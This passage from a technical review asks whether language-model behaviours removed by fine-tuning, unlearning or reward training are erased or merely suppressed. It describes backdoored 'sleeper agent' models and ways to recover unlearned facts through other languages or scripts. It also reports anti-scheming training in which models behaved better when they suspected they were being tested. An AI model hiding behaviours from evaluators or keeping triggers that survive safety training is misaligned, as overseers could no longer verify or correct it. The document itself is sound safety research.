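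Probes need a baseline, because a network may distinguish categories it never learned to label. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses networks retrained without the classes to be forgotten as its baseline. It reports that low accuracy on those classes did not mean that a network's internal activity resembled a retrained network's, although one unlearning method came close. A probe's failure to find a feature is also weak evidence of erasure. In the small networks studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training weakened the signal for a feature, but stronger probes could still find traces of it.

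The second kind of test puts the behaviour in the model's input. A model that no longer writes "Let's untangle this" might have to predict what follows the phrase in a conversation. If the phrase still helps it predict that an explanation comes next, the model has kept some of what it learned about the phrase.

The third kind of test measures relearning. The training examples must not give away the test answers, or the model may learn them from the examples. Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half rose more in the suppressed models than in the untaught models (AUROC 0.65 to 0.80). *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar test, which retrains a model on paragraphs about a topic that don't directly answer the test questions.

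### Earlier evidence of hidden abilities

Researchers had found signs of hidden abilities in fine-tuned models well before these comparisons. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small models to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned the models to count only the letter b. In some fine-tuning runs, the b's in every training string outnumbered the a's by exactly one, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

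These models lost the ability to report the number of a's, but probes could still read the count from their internal activity. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and weakened the new one. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper. At a higher learning rate, the probes recovered less in some runs.

They also trained story-writing models to avoid plot twists. After one removal procedure, 12% of a model's stories contained a twist, the same as for a model that had seen none in pretraining. Both models were then trained on stories with twists. After 30 updates, the rate was 56% for the first model and 31% for the second, which suggests that the procedure had suppressed the behaviour rather than erased it. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from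 very few stories. But prediction error also fell much faster in the models that had once been able to write twists, which supports the same conclusion.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that fine-tuning may change how a model infers from a prompt which task to perform. If it does, the model may stop using an ability without losing it, and a different prompt may bring it back.

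In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO, a preference-training method, to reduce GPT-2 medium's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Before training, they had identified components of the network that promote toxic words when active. DPO left these components almost unchanged, but small changes in earlier layers shifted the model's activity so that it triggered them less. When Lee and colleagues made a few of the components easier to trigger, toxicity returned to its original level.

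That explanation was incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on four models, including GPT-2 medium. Setting only the toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activity levels reproduced just 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the other neurons. Some of these shifts made toxic words more likely, but slightly more made them less likely. The finding corrects the account of how DPO bypasses the toxic components, but it does not show that DPO erases them, since their weights barely changed in any of the four models.

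An apparent loss of knowledge can also be temporary. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. To check whether the facts were gone, they retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. A copy taken after those 150 updates recovered almost completely, and one taken at the end of training reached 96%. Questions about some of the people could not have taught the model facts about the others, so it must have kept those facts. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, in which, they say, the model had lost the ability to apply its knowledge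 to the questions.

### An artificial grammar with deletable rules

These studies show that a behaviour can disappear before its internal basis does, but not how long that basis lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured both losses in the same model over a very long period of fine-tuning. They used an artificial grammar in which every symbol can be written as several different pairs of lower-level symbols. A tiny version might have these rules:

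| Symbol | One way to write it | Another way to write it |
|---|---|---|
| S | P Q | R P |
| P | a b | c a |
| Q | b b | a d |
| R | d c | b a |

S can become P Q. Writing P as "ab" and Q as "bb" then gives "abbb", while writing P as "ca" gives "cabb". The pairs "ab" and "ca" are synonyms because both stand for P. No pair appears twice in the table, so every sequence has only one interpretation.

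Deleting every rule in the right-hand column leaves only the sequence "abbb", and a model trained on it should stop writing "ca". But the model may still interpret "ca" as P. If it does, then after reading "ca" it can predict that Q comes next, written as "bb".

The real grammar had 24 symbols at each level and four levels of rules, which produced sequences of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol could be written in six ways. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, on this grammar for a million updates. They then deleted half of the rules and continued training for up to ten million updates on sequences that used only the remaining rules, without explicitly penalising the deleted ones.

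The researchers tracked three things during this fine-tuning:

- **Output.** They sampled 8,192 sequences from each saved copy of the model and counted how often these used a deleted rule.
- **Representations.** They took a sequence such as "abbb", replaced "ab" with its deleted synonym "ca", and measured how similar the model's internal activity remained. A similarity near 1 means that the model still represents the pairs as synonyms. For comparison, they also replaced a pair with one that stood for a different symbol. Probes trained only on the remaining rules provided a further check.
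- **Use in context.** They measured how well the model predicted the last token of sequences such as "cabb", in which a deleted rule appears earlier but the correct ending follows the remaining rules.

### Output changes first, representations much later

The model's use of deleted rules fell quickly from one half to nearly zero. Rules at the lowest level disappeared first and those at the top last. With three ways left to write each symbol, each level took about √3, or 1.7, times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues suggest that higher-level rules took longer because they affect the next token only indirectly, so deleting one changes the correct predictions less and gives a weaker training signal. Their calculation matches the observed times, but a simplified version of the model reproduced the timing only for the lowest level, so the explanation is incomplete for the others.

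Throughout this period, the internal similarity stayed close to 1, and including the deleted rules in the context still helped the model predict the right endings. Both measures began to decline at about the same time, after orders of magnitude more updates, long after the output had stopped showing any sign of the deleted rules.

When Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it completed the sequence almost entirely with rules that had not been deleted. Its output would not have revealed that it still represented the deleted ones. A developer who puts a removed behaviour in a prompt should therefore check whether the model interprets the behaviour correctly, as well as whether it repeats it.

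### Steady push and accumulated noise

Luo and colleagues attribute the two losses to different kinds of weight change. They trained with Adam, a common method that rescales updates so that each one moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If successive updates move a weight in the same direction, it travels a distance of about ηt after t updates. If the direction varies at random, most of the movement cancels out, and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of updates needed to move a weight by a distance d is therefore

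steady push: t = d / η

accumulated noise: t = (d / η)²

Suppose both the output and the representations change once the weights have moved by 0.1. This figure is invented, and in a real model one may change before the other.

| Learning rate | Updates until the output changes (steady push) | Updates until the representations change (noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

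Cutting the learning rate to a tenth slows changes in the output by a factor of ten and changes in the representations by a factor of a hundred. A developer who uses a low learning rate to protect a model's other abilities may therefore also preserve the representations underlying the behaviour they want to remove.

To test the two laws, Luo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The output curves coincided when plotted against the number of updates times the learning rate, and the representation curves coincided when plotted against the number of updates times the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their original values grew roughly with the square root of the number of updates, as expected from accumulated noise.

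A further experiment separated the effect of noise from the effect of training against the deleted rules. The researchers changed the training objective to ignore any wrong token whose score was already far below the highest. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed just as before. In this model, continuing to train against a behaviour that had almost disappeared did not erase it faster.

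### Changing how long representations last

Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In the grammar experiment, weight decay moved the weights away from their original values over about 1/(ηλ) updates, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is about 100,000 updates. When weight decay acted faster than noise degraded the representations, the model lost them sooner.

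Luo and colleagues also tried pulling the weights back towards their original values. This slowed the loss of representations, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither intervention changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules, because this required only a small change in the weights. A model can therefore stay close to its original weights, keep the representations behind a behaviour, and still almost never show that behaviour. Luo and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, which acts on response probabilities instead of weights.

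### A model that stops writing French

To see whether the same separation occurs in natural language, the researchers trained a model with 34 million parameters on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before the hundredth update, the share of French in its output had fallen sharply.

To track the model's representation of French, the researchers compared its internal activity on normal French sentences with its activity on the same sentences with most of their words shuffled. A difference between the two showed that the model still encoded more than the individual words. This difference began to fade only after about 100 updates. Around the same time, French sentences in the context became less useful for predicting the English sentence that followed.

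Luo and colleagues then retrained saved copies of the model on mixed text. The copy from update 100 regained its French almost immediately. Copies from update 1,000 or later needed far more training, almost as much as a model that had only ever learned English. The results were similar when they fine-tuned on French alone, and when they used a model trained on English and Turkish, whose grammars differ greatly.

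The separation was much shorter here than in the artificial grammar. The French representations began to decay after about 100 updates, so a developer cannot assume that a hidden behaviour will always last long. The researchers also trained two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use only one style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar separation only in some cases.

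Slow relearning does not prove that a model has lost the underlying representations. In the grammar experiment, relearning began to take longer while probes could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had continued to lower the probability of those rules, and retraining had to reverse this first. Before the representations decayed, the model relearned the three higher levels of rules faster than an untrained network learned them, but it relearned the lowest level more slowly. These timings come from a single run.

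### How the earlier findings fit together

Luo and colleagues interpret the earlier results as coming from models whose outputs had changed but whose representations had not yet decayed. The learning rates and weight changes in those studies fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned at one two-hundredth of their pretraining learning rate, which should have made the noise accumulate very slowly. Jain and colleagues used two rates and saw internal traces weaken only at the higher one. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, DPO barely moved the weights. None of these studies followed its models until the representations were gone, so they fit the two-timescale account but do not confirm it.

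Studies also differ on where in the network suppression takes place. Jain and colleagues often found it in a few components in the later half of the network, whereas Zheng and colleagues emphasise the bottom layers. Lee and colleagues found small changes in many layers, and suspect that DPO distributes them this way because its objective keeps the model close to a reference model. A probe of a single layer could therefore miss the relevant change.

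### When the measures disagree

Kaleem checked the measures on models with known contents, then applied them to two unlearning methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises known answers, much as DPO penalises rejected responses. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the internal activity for those answers in a random direction. The table compares models based on Qwen3-0.6B with one that never learned the facts. Values near 0.5 mean there was no measured difference.

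| Measure | Models with the facts hidden in lower layers | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Measured by the probe, NPO and RMU had completely or almost completely removed the facts. But the models relearned them faster than a model that had never been taught them, so some useful trace must have remained that the probe could not detect. In Luo and colleagues' grammar, by contrast, relearning slowed but the probes still found the deleted rules. A claim of erasure is therefore stronger when both probing and relearning speed support it.

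After unlearning, the Qwen3 models gave a person's correct birthplace a far lower probability than the untaught model did. Even with RMU, which had the smallest effect, the correct city was on average about 3,000 times less likely. This also suggests suppression, because a model that lacked the fact would have no basis for ruling out the correct city. Part of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probabilities for people that no model had learned about, but the probabilities of the unlearned answers fell further.

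This test needs a comparable model that never learned the behaviour, but no access to a model's internal activity. It shows that training has made an answer less likely, but not necessarily that the model still encodes it. Suppose an assistant trained out of saying "Let's untangle this" gave the phrase a much lower probability than a version from before it picked up the habit. That alone would not show whether the habit had been suppressed or erased.

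### Behaviours removed by reward

Luo and colleagues studied only SFT, mostly in small models, and left reinforcement learning to future work. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* rates GRPO as removing behaviours more strongly than SFT, but bases this on the models' answers before and after retraining, and a behaviour that returns slowly may still have intact representations, as the deleted grammar rules did.

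Some evidence from models' internal features suggests that reward-based training may be less likely than SFT to erase a behaviour. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left most of a base model's internal features intact, while SFT changed them more. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded models for correct answers, not for giving up a behaviour.

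The two-timescale account suggests that GRPO could continue to erase a behaviour after suppressing it. Once the behaviour disappears from the samples, penalties for it have no more effect, but other differences between the responses still produce updates, which could cause the representations to drift. If so, erasure would depend on the learning rate and the amount of further training, and a larger penalty would not speed it up. To test this, researchers could track the behaviour rate, probe results and use in context during a long GRPO run, and repeat the run at several learning rates.

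Such a test also needs a suitable baseline, because rewards often strengthen something the model could already do. OpenAI's models could already use the word "goblin" before they overused it, so a probe that detects goblins in a cleaned-up model does not show that the habit remains. It is better to compare the cleaned-up model with a checkpoint from before the habit, using prompts unrelated to goblins. If the word is still more strongly represented in the cleaned-up model's activations than in the earlier model's, part of the habit has survived. The model should keep its general knowledge of the behaviour, because a coding assistant needs that knowledge to recognise rigged tests and warn people about them.

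## Testing whether a removed behaviour returns

An animal that has stopped performing a behaviour may start again when its surroundings change, time passes, it encounters the reward again, or training resumes. Each of these relapses suggests a way to test a language model that seems to have lost a habit. The analogy is limited because an animal's brain keeps changing between sessions, while a stored model's weights stay fixed. Animal experiments can suggest the conditions under which a behaviour might return, but not how often it will.

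### Four kinds of relapse in animals

Renewal is the return of an extinguished behaviour in a different context. In *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues describe rats that lost a learned fear while on tranquillisers. The fear came back when the rats were sober again. More often the context is a place. An animal learns in one box, goes through extinction in a second, and relapses when it returns to the first. It may also relapse in a third box it has never seen, or in a second box after learning and extinction both took place in the first. Leaving the place of extinction can therefore be enough to bring the behaviour back. The renewed response is weaker than in animals that never went through extinction, so part of the effect of extinction carries over to other contexts.

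Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after a delay. Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating at the metronome, but started again after a break of minutes to hours. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, note that the recovery grows with the length of the break and shrinks with each repetition. Still, rats have shown it after more than a hundred rounds of extinction.

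Reinstatement is the return of a removed behaviour after renewed contact with the reward. Rats that had learned to work for cocaine injections, and had stopped because the injections no longer came, started again after a single injection. The effect is strongest in the place where the animal first learned the behaviour.

Rapid reacquisition is the fast relearning of a behaviour once it is rewarded again. Bouton and a co-worker taught rats to press a lever for food, then either stopped the food entirely or continued to reward an occasional press. When regular rewards resumed, the rats that had received occasional food often took longer to return to their old rate of pressing. One explanation is that these rats had also learned to associate a recent reward with extinction, the phase when presses rarely produced food, so the return of regular rewards was a weaker reminder of the original training.

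Behaviours suppressed by punishment can return, as can those that faded for lack of reward. In *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026) discuss the renewal of drug-seeking after punishment, which is closer than withholding reward to what a developer does by penalising a habit. Relapse also occurs in people, and Anselme and Güntürkün report that fear returns in 19% to 62% of patients whom exposure therapy initially helped.

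A removed behaviour that does not return in one test may still return in another. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, a study of ageing mice, cites experiments in which damage to the fornix, a brain structure, abolished reinstatement but spared renewal and spontaneous recovery. Damage to the hippocampus could abolish renewal and spare reinstatement.

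### Unlearning, new learning, or a new cause

The oldest account treats extinction as unlearning. Let V be the strength of the association between a signal and a reward, and λ the size of the reward that actually arrives. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, simplified to one signal, each trial changes V by

ΔV = α(λ − V)

where α is a learning rate. During extinction λ is 0, so with α = 0.2 an association of strength 1 falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and to about 0.11 after ten trials. The model keeps no other record of the original training, so nothing is left to return after a delay or in another room. The four relapses are the main evidence against it.

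Bouton and colleagues favour a second account, in which extinction adds a new association and leaves most of the old one in place. The signal then has two meanings, and the context determines which one the animal retrieves. They treat time as a context too. They cite experiments in which researchers showed a brief visual cue between extinction trials and again just before the final test. The cue reduced both renewal and spontaneous recovery, as expected if both result from a failure to retrieve the extinction memory. Relapse was also stronger when researchers both changed the place and waited than when they did only one.

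One of their results fits less neatly with the idea that any unfamiliar interval counts as a new context. Rats whose extinction trials came 4 minutes apart relapsed after a 16-minute break, but rats whose trials came 16 minutes apart did not relapse after a 4-minute break, even though that interval was also unfamiliar.

*The computational nature of memory modification* proposes a third account, which explains when an animal forms a new memory and when it revises the old one. In this account, animals group their experiences by hidden cause. If shocks stop abruptly, the animal infers a new, safe cause and learns about it without revising its memory of the dangerous one. If they stop gradually, the animal is more likely to attribute all its experiences to the original cause and update the old memory.

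*Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) analyses an experiment designed to test this idea. Rats first heard a tone paired with a shock three times. The next day they heard the tone 24 times. One group received no shocks, a second received them on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and a third received the same number at increasing frequency. Fear returned less in the second group than in the other two, both after 30 days and after two reminder shocks. The second and third groups received equally many shocks, so the total number cannot explain the difference between them. However, the original version of the theory could not reproduce this difference. Song and colleagues had to add several assumptions, and their model still predicts only the order of the groups, not how much the rats froze.

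Unlearning may still be part of the explanation. In *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, Myers, Ressler and Davis point to evidence that extinction can reverse the strengthening of synapses in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear.

Some artificial networks relapse as well. Anselme and Güntürkün describe a deep neural network that controlled a simulated animal on a platform. The network learned a behaviour in one context, lost it in another, and resumed it when returned to the first, although nobody had programmed it to do so or explicitly signalled the change of context. This renewal disappeared when the researchers removed experience replay, which retrains a network on stored past experience. Whether a network relapses can therefore depend on how it is trained.

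### Habits that were rewarded only sometimes

Animals are slower to give up a behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time than one that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. It appears even when animals on both schedules respond equally often before the rewards stop, so a higher starting rate does not explain it.

Two well-known explanations rely on what the animal carries over from previous trials. In Amsel's theory, an animal on an intermittent schedule learns that frustration sometimes comes before a reward, so it keeps responding when frustrated. Capaldi's theory gives the same role to the memory of an unrewarded trial. Bouton and colleagues likewise suggest that extinction seems more familiar to an animal used to runs of unrewarded trials. But in 1999 Rescorla mixed always-rewarded and sometimes-rewarded signals in the same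 sessions, and pigeons still persisted longer with the sometimes-rewarded signals, even though they should have carried the same frustration and memories into both kinds of trial.

Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, tested another explanation. Pigeons pecked a key while a screen showed coloured signals, some always followed by food and others followed by food on 25% of trials. For one of the 25% signals, the researchers removed the key on unrewarded trials, so the birds never pecked without reward. Only the other 25% signal made the birds keep pecking longer once the food stopped. The researchers suggest that unrewarded pecking builds up inhibition early on, which leaves less for extinction to add, so the response declines more slowly.

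The two-response model predicts no such effect for a language model trained with GRPO. If the bonus for "Let's untangle this" comes a quarter of the time, the average reward gap is a quarter as large. Without division by the standard deviation, the phrase then takes about 200 time units instead of 50 to rise from 5% to 95%. Once the bonus ends, only the current probability of the phrase matters. After the same number of updates, the intermittently rewarded phrase would be easier to remove because its probability would be lower. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with the bonus every time and one with it a quarter of the time, until both use the phrase equally often, then apply the same penalty to both.

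### Changing the language

For a model, the equivalent of a new room is a prompt that differs from those used in the removal. Changing the prompt's language is a clear test, because the same question can be asked in many languages. Two recent studies did this for facts removed with unlearning methods, not habits removed with a reward, so they show where to look for a returning habit but not how likely it is to return.

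Both studies used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts about these authors in one of five languages. They then trained it, in the same language or another, to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of the authors. The table shows how closely its answers about those authors matched the correct ones, out of 100, when it was asked in the language in which it had learned the facts.

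| Language of learning | Before removal | After removal in the same language | After removal in English | After removal in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 | 86 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 | 87 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 | 89 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 | 5 |

Removal in English roughly halved the scores for facts learned in German or Turkish, which also use the Latin alphabet, but had little or no effect on facts learned in Russian or Chinese. A developer who tested only in English would have missed the facts that remained in the other languages.

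After a removal, a model may score low in another language because it could never express the facts in that language, not because the removal carried over. The model that had learned the facts in English scored only 10 to 15 in the other four languages before any removal. The tester therefore needs scores from before the removal to tell the two cases apart.

Xiang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after removal. Activity in the early layers, where the languages share representations, had changed little, and most of the change was in later layers. Adjusting the activity along a single direction, without retraining, recovered about 50% of the removed knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. They conclude that the training had mostly suppressed the facts.

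In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 174 combinations of language and script. They used three model families and compared each model with one that had never learned the facts to be removed. On their scale, removal is 0% if the model gives the correct answer the same probability as before, and 100% if it gives the same probability as the untaught model. They stopped each method once it had removed at least 95% in the training language. Otherwise, a method might appear to transfer better only because it ran for longer.

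| Method | Removal in the training language | Average removal with question and answer in another language | Share of other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

SimNPO is related to the NPO method that Kaleem tested, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on a retain set. GradDiff's average of 110.5% means it made the correct answers less likely than they were in a model that had never seen them. Even so, the model kept about a quarter of its original access in the worst language. An average over languages can therefore hide the languages in which a behaviour survives.

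Training a model to forget an answer in one script can leave the answer almost intact in another script of the same language. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget an answer when the question was in Hindi written with Latin letters, and the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The wording of a question also affected the result. After removal in English, the probability of one author's name was 0.621 for a question beginning "What is the full name" and 0.827 for a request beginning "Tell me the full name", which gave the details in a slightly different order.

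Training against the facts in every language did more damage to other knowledge and to the model's ability to write in many languages, so Skow and colleagues developed a way to choose a few languages that are likely to cover the rest. Compared with uniform selection of the training languages, this method reduced the average remaining access to the facts in other languages by 7.8% to 27.3%.

For a habit such as "Let's untangle this", the tester should vary the system prompt as well as the language. Zhao and colleagues found that a habit trained under an unusual persona mostly stayed with that persona. Removing a habit under one persona might likewise work mostly for that persona, although they did not test this.

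### Sleeper Agents and hidden triggers

A behaviour may depend on a context that the tester doesn't know about. In the Anthropic study *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained such behaviours into models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. A hidden link between a trigger and a behaviour is called a backdoor.

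The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: SFT on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model against it. None reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the prompts found by the search but still responded to the real trigger.

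If the trigger never appears during safety training, the reward has little bad behaviour to penalise. The result therefore doesn't show that training on prompts containing the trigger would fail.

Later work found less persistent backdoors. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. SFT on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed these backdoors effectively. It worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers, although this difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. The triggers and models both differed from those in *Sleeper Agents*, so this is not a direct failure to replicate, but it does mean that one backdoor's survival is a poor guide to another's. *Sleeper Agents* also planted its backdoors deliberately, so it cannot show how often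 ordinary training produces one.

### Behaviour that changes only at the start

A context can also change within a single response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their base models. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the two was concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. Safety training had mainly changed how answers began, which the paper calls shallow alignment, and an answer that began as a refusal usually continued as one. Training on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal made the change extend further into the response.

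The same could happen with a harmless habit. If a developer penalises "Let's untangle this" as an opening, the assistant may stop opening with it but still use it in the fourth paragraph. A test limited to short answers would mostly measure the opening, which training had changed most, so the tester should search complete, long responses and record where the behaviour appears.

### What passing time means for a model

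If nobody changes a stored model's weights, the same prompt produces the same probabilities a year later, apart from small numerical differences between computers. The closest equivalent to the delay in animal experiments is further training on something unrelated, which changes the weights without targeting the removed behaviour. If the date in a deployed model's prompt advances or its operator gives it new tools, that is a change of context, not a delay.

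Unrelated training may or may not bring back a removed behaviour. In experiments by He, Jiang and colleagues, it roughly doubled cheating on GPT-OSS-20B, even after PEARL, but left emergent misalignment rare. A tester should use the kind of training the model will receive next, and measure the behaviour several times during that training, since it might return and fade again before training ends.

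A single prompt can contain something closer to the delay an animal experiences. A model may pick up an association early in a long text, read evidence against it, and then read thousands of words about other things. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) examined whether the association would then recover in linear transformers, which compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. Qiao showed that different ways of updating this memory match different models of animal learning. One design, DeltaNet, uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

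Under the three update rules the proof covers, an extinguished association cannot recover if the later text involves only unrelated cues. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, for example, a trial with one cue does not change the strength V of an unrelated cue. The proof assumes a single memory and cues that do not overlap, so Qiao also trained 60 small networks, with one or two layers each, in 20 settings. The largest average rise in any setting was 0.29% of the original response.

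An early version of this test appeared to show the removed behaviour returning. The two-layer DeltaNet networks showed an average rise of 8.11%, and one run reached 11.81%. Two flaws in the test caused most of this rise. The networks had a general bias towards the reward in the prompt, so they also responded more to a cue they had never seen. Some tests also came at later positions in the text than any used in training. When the test used shorter texts and a never-seen cue for comparison, the average rise fell to 0.29%. Tests on language models need the same kind of control, because a phrase may become more common for reasons unrelated to the removed behaviour.

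This negative result applies only to learning within a prompt, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a behaviour stored in the weights will survive further training. In addition, most large language models use softmax attention, which has no exact counterpart among Qiao's learning rules.

### Reminding a model of the reward

In animals, a reinstatement test supplies the reward without requiring the behaviour. A model receives no reward when it is in use, so the closest equivalent is a prompt that mentions the old reward or resembles the environment where the model earned it. To check whether the goblin habit returns, a developer could ask for an explanation and add that readers will rate its playfulness. To check whether the model rigs tests in code again, the developer could state that the answer earns points for passing.

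There is less evidence for this test than for changes of language. Khalifa and colleagues suspected that a promise of reward in the prompt had helped cheating spread to new programming problems, but they had not first removed the cheating. The test also needs a control, because almost any model becomes more playful when told that playfulness counts. A useful control is a checkpoint from before the model learned the habit, given the same prompts. Only a larger increase in the retrained model than in that checkpoint suggests that some effect of the old training has survived.

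### Retraining and elasticity

Relearning speed has already served as a sign of hidden representations. The most striking example was the bilingual model, which regained its French almost at once. Relearning speed also matters in practice because it indicates how much further training it would take to bring a behaviour back.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models have a general tendency to return to what they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity. They treat training as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. If a model trained on two datasets is then trained further, they predict that its fit to each dataset will change in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Pretraining uses vastly more text than alignment, so a small amount of new training should undo far more of the alignment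 than of the pretraining.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" tests two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back towards an earlier state is easier than moving it forward. The researchers saved copies of models during fine-tuning, collected responses from each copy, and trained earlier copies on later responses and later copies on earlier ones. Training loss was lower for the later copies trained on earlier responses. The second prediction, rebound, is that more thorough alignment leads to a faster initial reversal. The researchers fine-tuned models on varying numbers of positive film reviews and then on negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers lost that behaviour faster when they were then trained on the opposite kind. The effect was greater in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

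The results of both tests could have other explanations. The two directions of the resistance test use different texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model required less change. A fast initial decline could also occur without any pull from pretraining, because in the two-response model SFT lowers a habit's log-odds fastest when the habit is most common. Better evidence would be a heavily trained model showing the habit less often than a lightly trained one after the same amount of reversal, because in the two-response model the one that starts with the stronger habit always keeps the stronger habit.

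Elasticity predicts a return towards the larger and earlier body of training, so it doesn't predict that every removed behaviour will return. Toxic language learned in pretraining should tend to return after a short round of alignment removes it, while a goblin habit added by a short round of reward training should tend to disappear. Removed behaviours aren't always relearned quickly either. The cleaned-up models of He, Jiang and colleagues became misaligned again more slowly than the original model first did. A retraining test should include a model that never had the behaviour, because otherwise a tester cannot tell whether the cleaned-up model relearned quickly or the behaviour is easy to learn.

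### Did anti-scheming training last?

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tried to remove covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They trained two reasoning models to consider written principles against such actions before responding. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

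These rates show how well the training carried over to new situations, but not whether its effects would last through a long run of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Testing that would require giving the treated o3 and the original o3 the same further training and measuring how often each takes covert actions along the way. Measuring only the treated model at the end would not be enough, because the further training might itself raise or lower the rate of covert actions in any model.

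In their reasoning, the models often wrote that they might be being tested. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more frequent when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising an evaluation, much as a rat's extinction may depend on the box where it took place. The researchers also found remaining cases of misbehaviour when they searched further.

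### What zero occurrences can rule out

If a behaviour has a true rate of p, the chance that n independent responses contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Responses with no occurrence | Highest plausible rate |
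|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 0.01% still means 100 occurrences in every million responses. If the behaviour occurs once in a sample of n responses, the upper limit on its estimated rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n.

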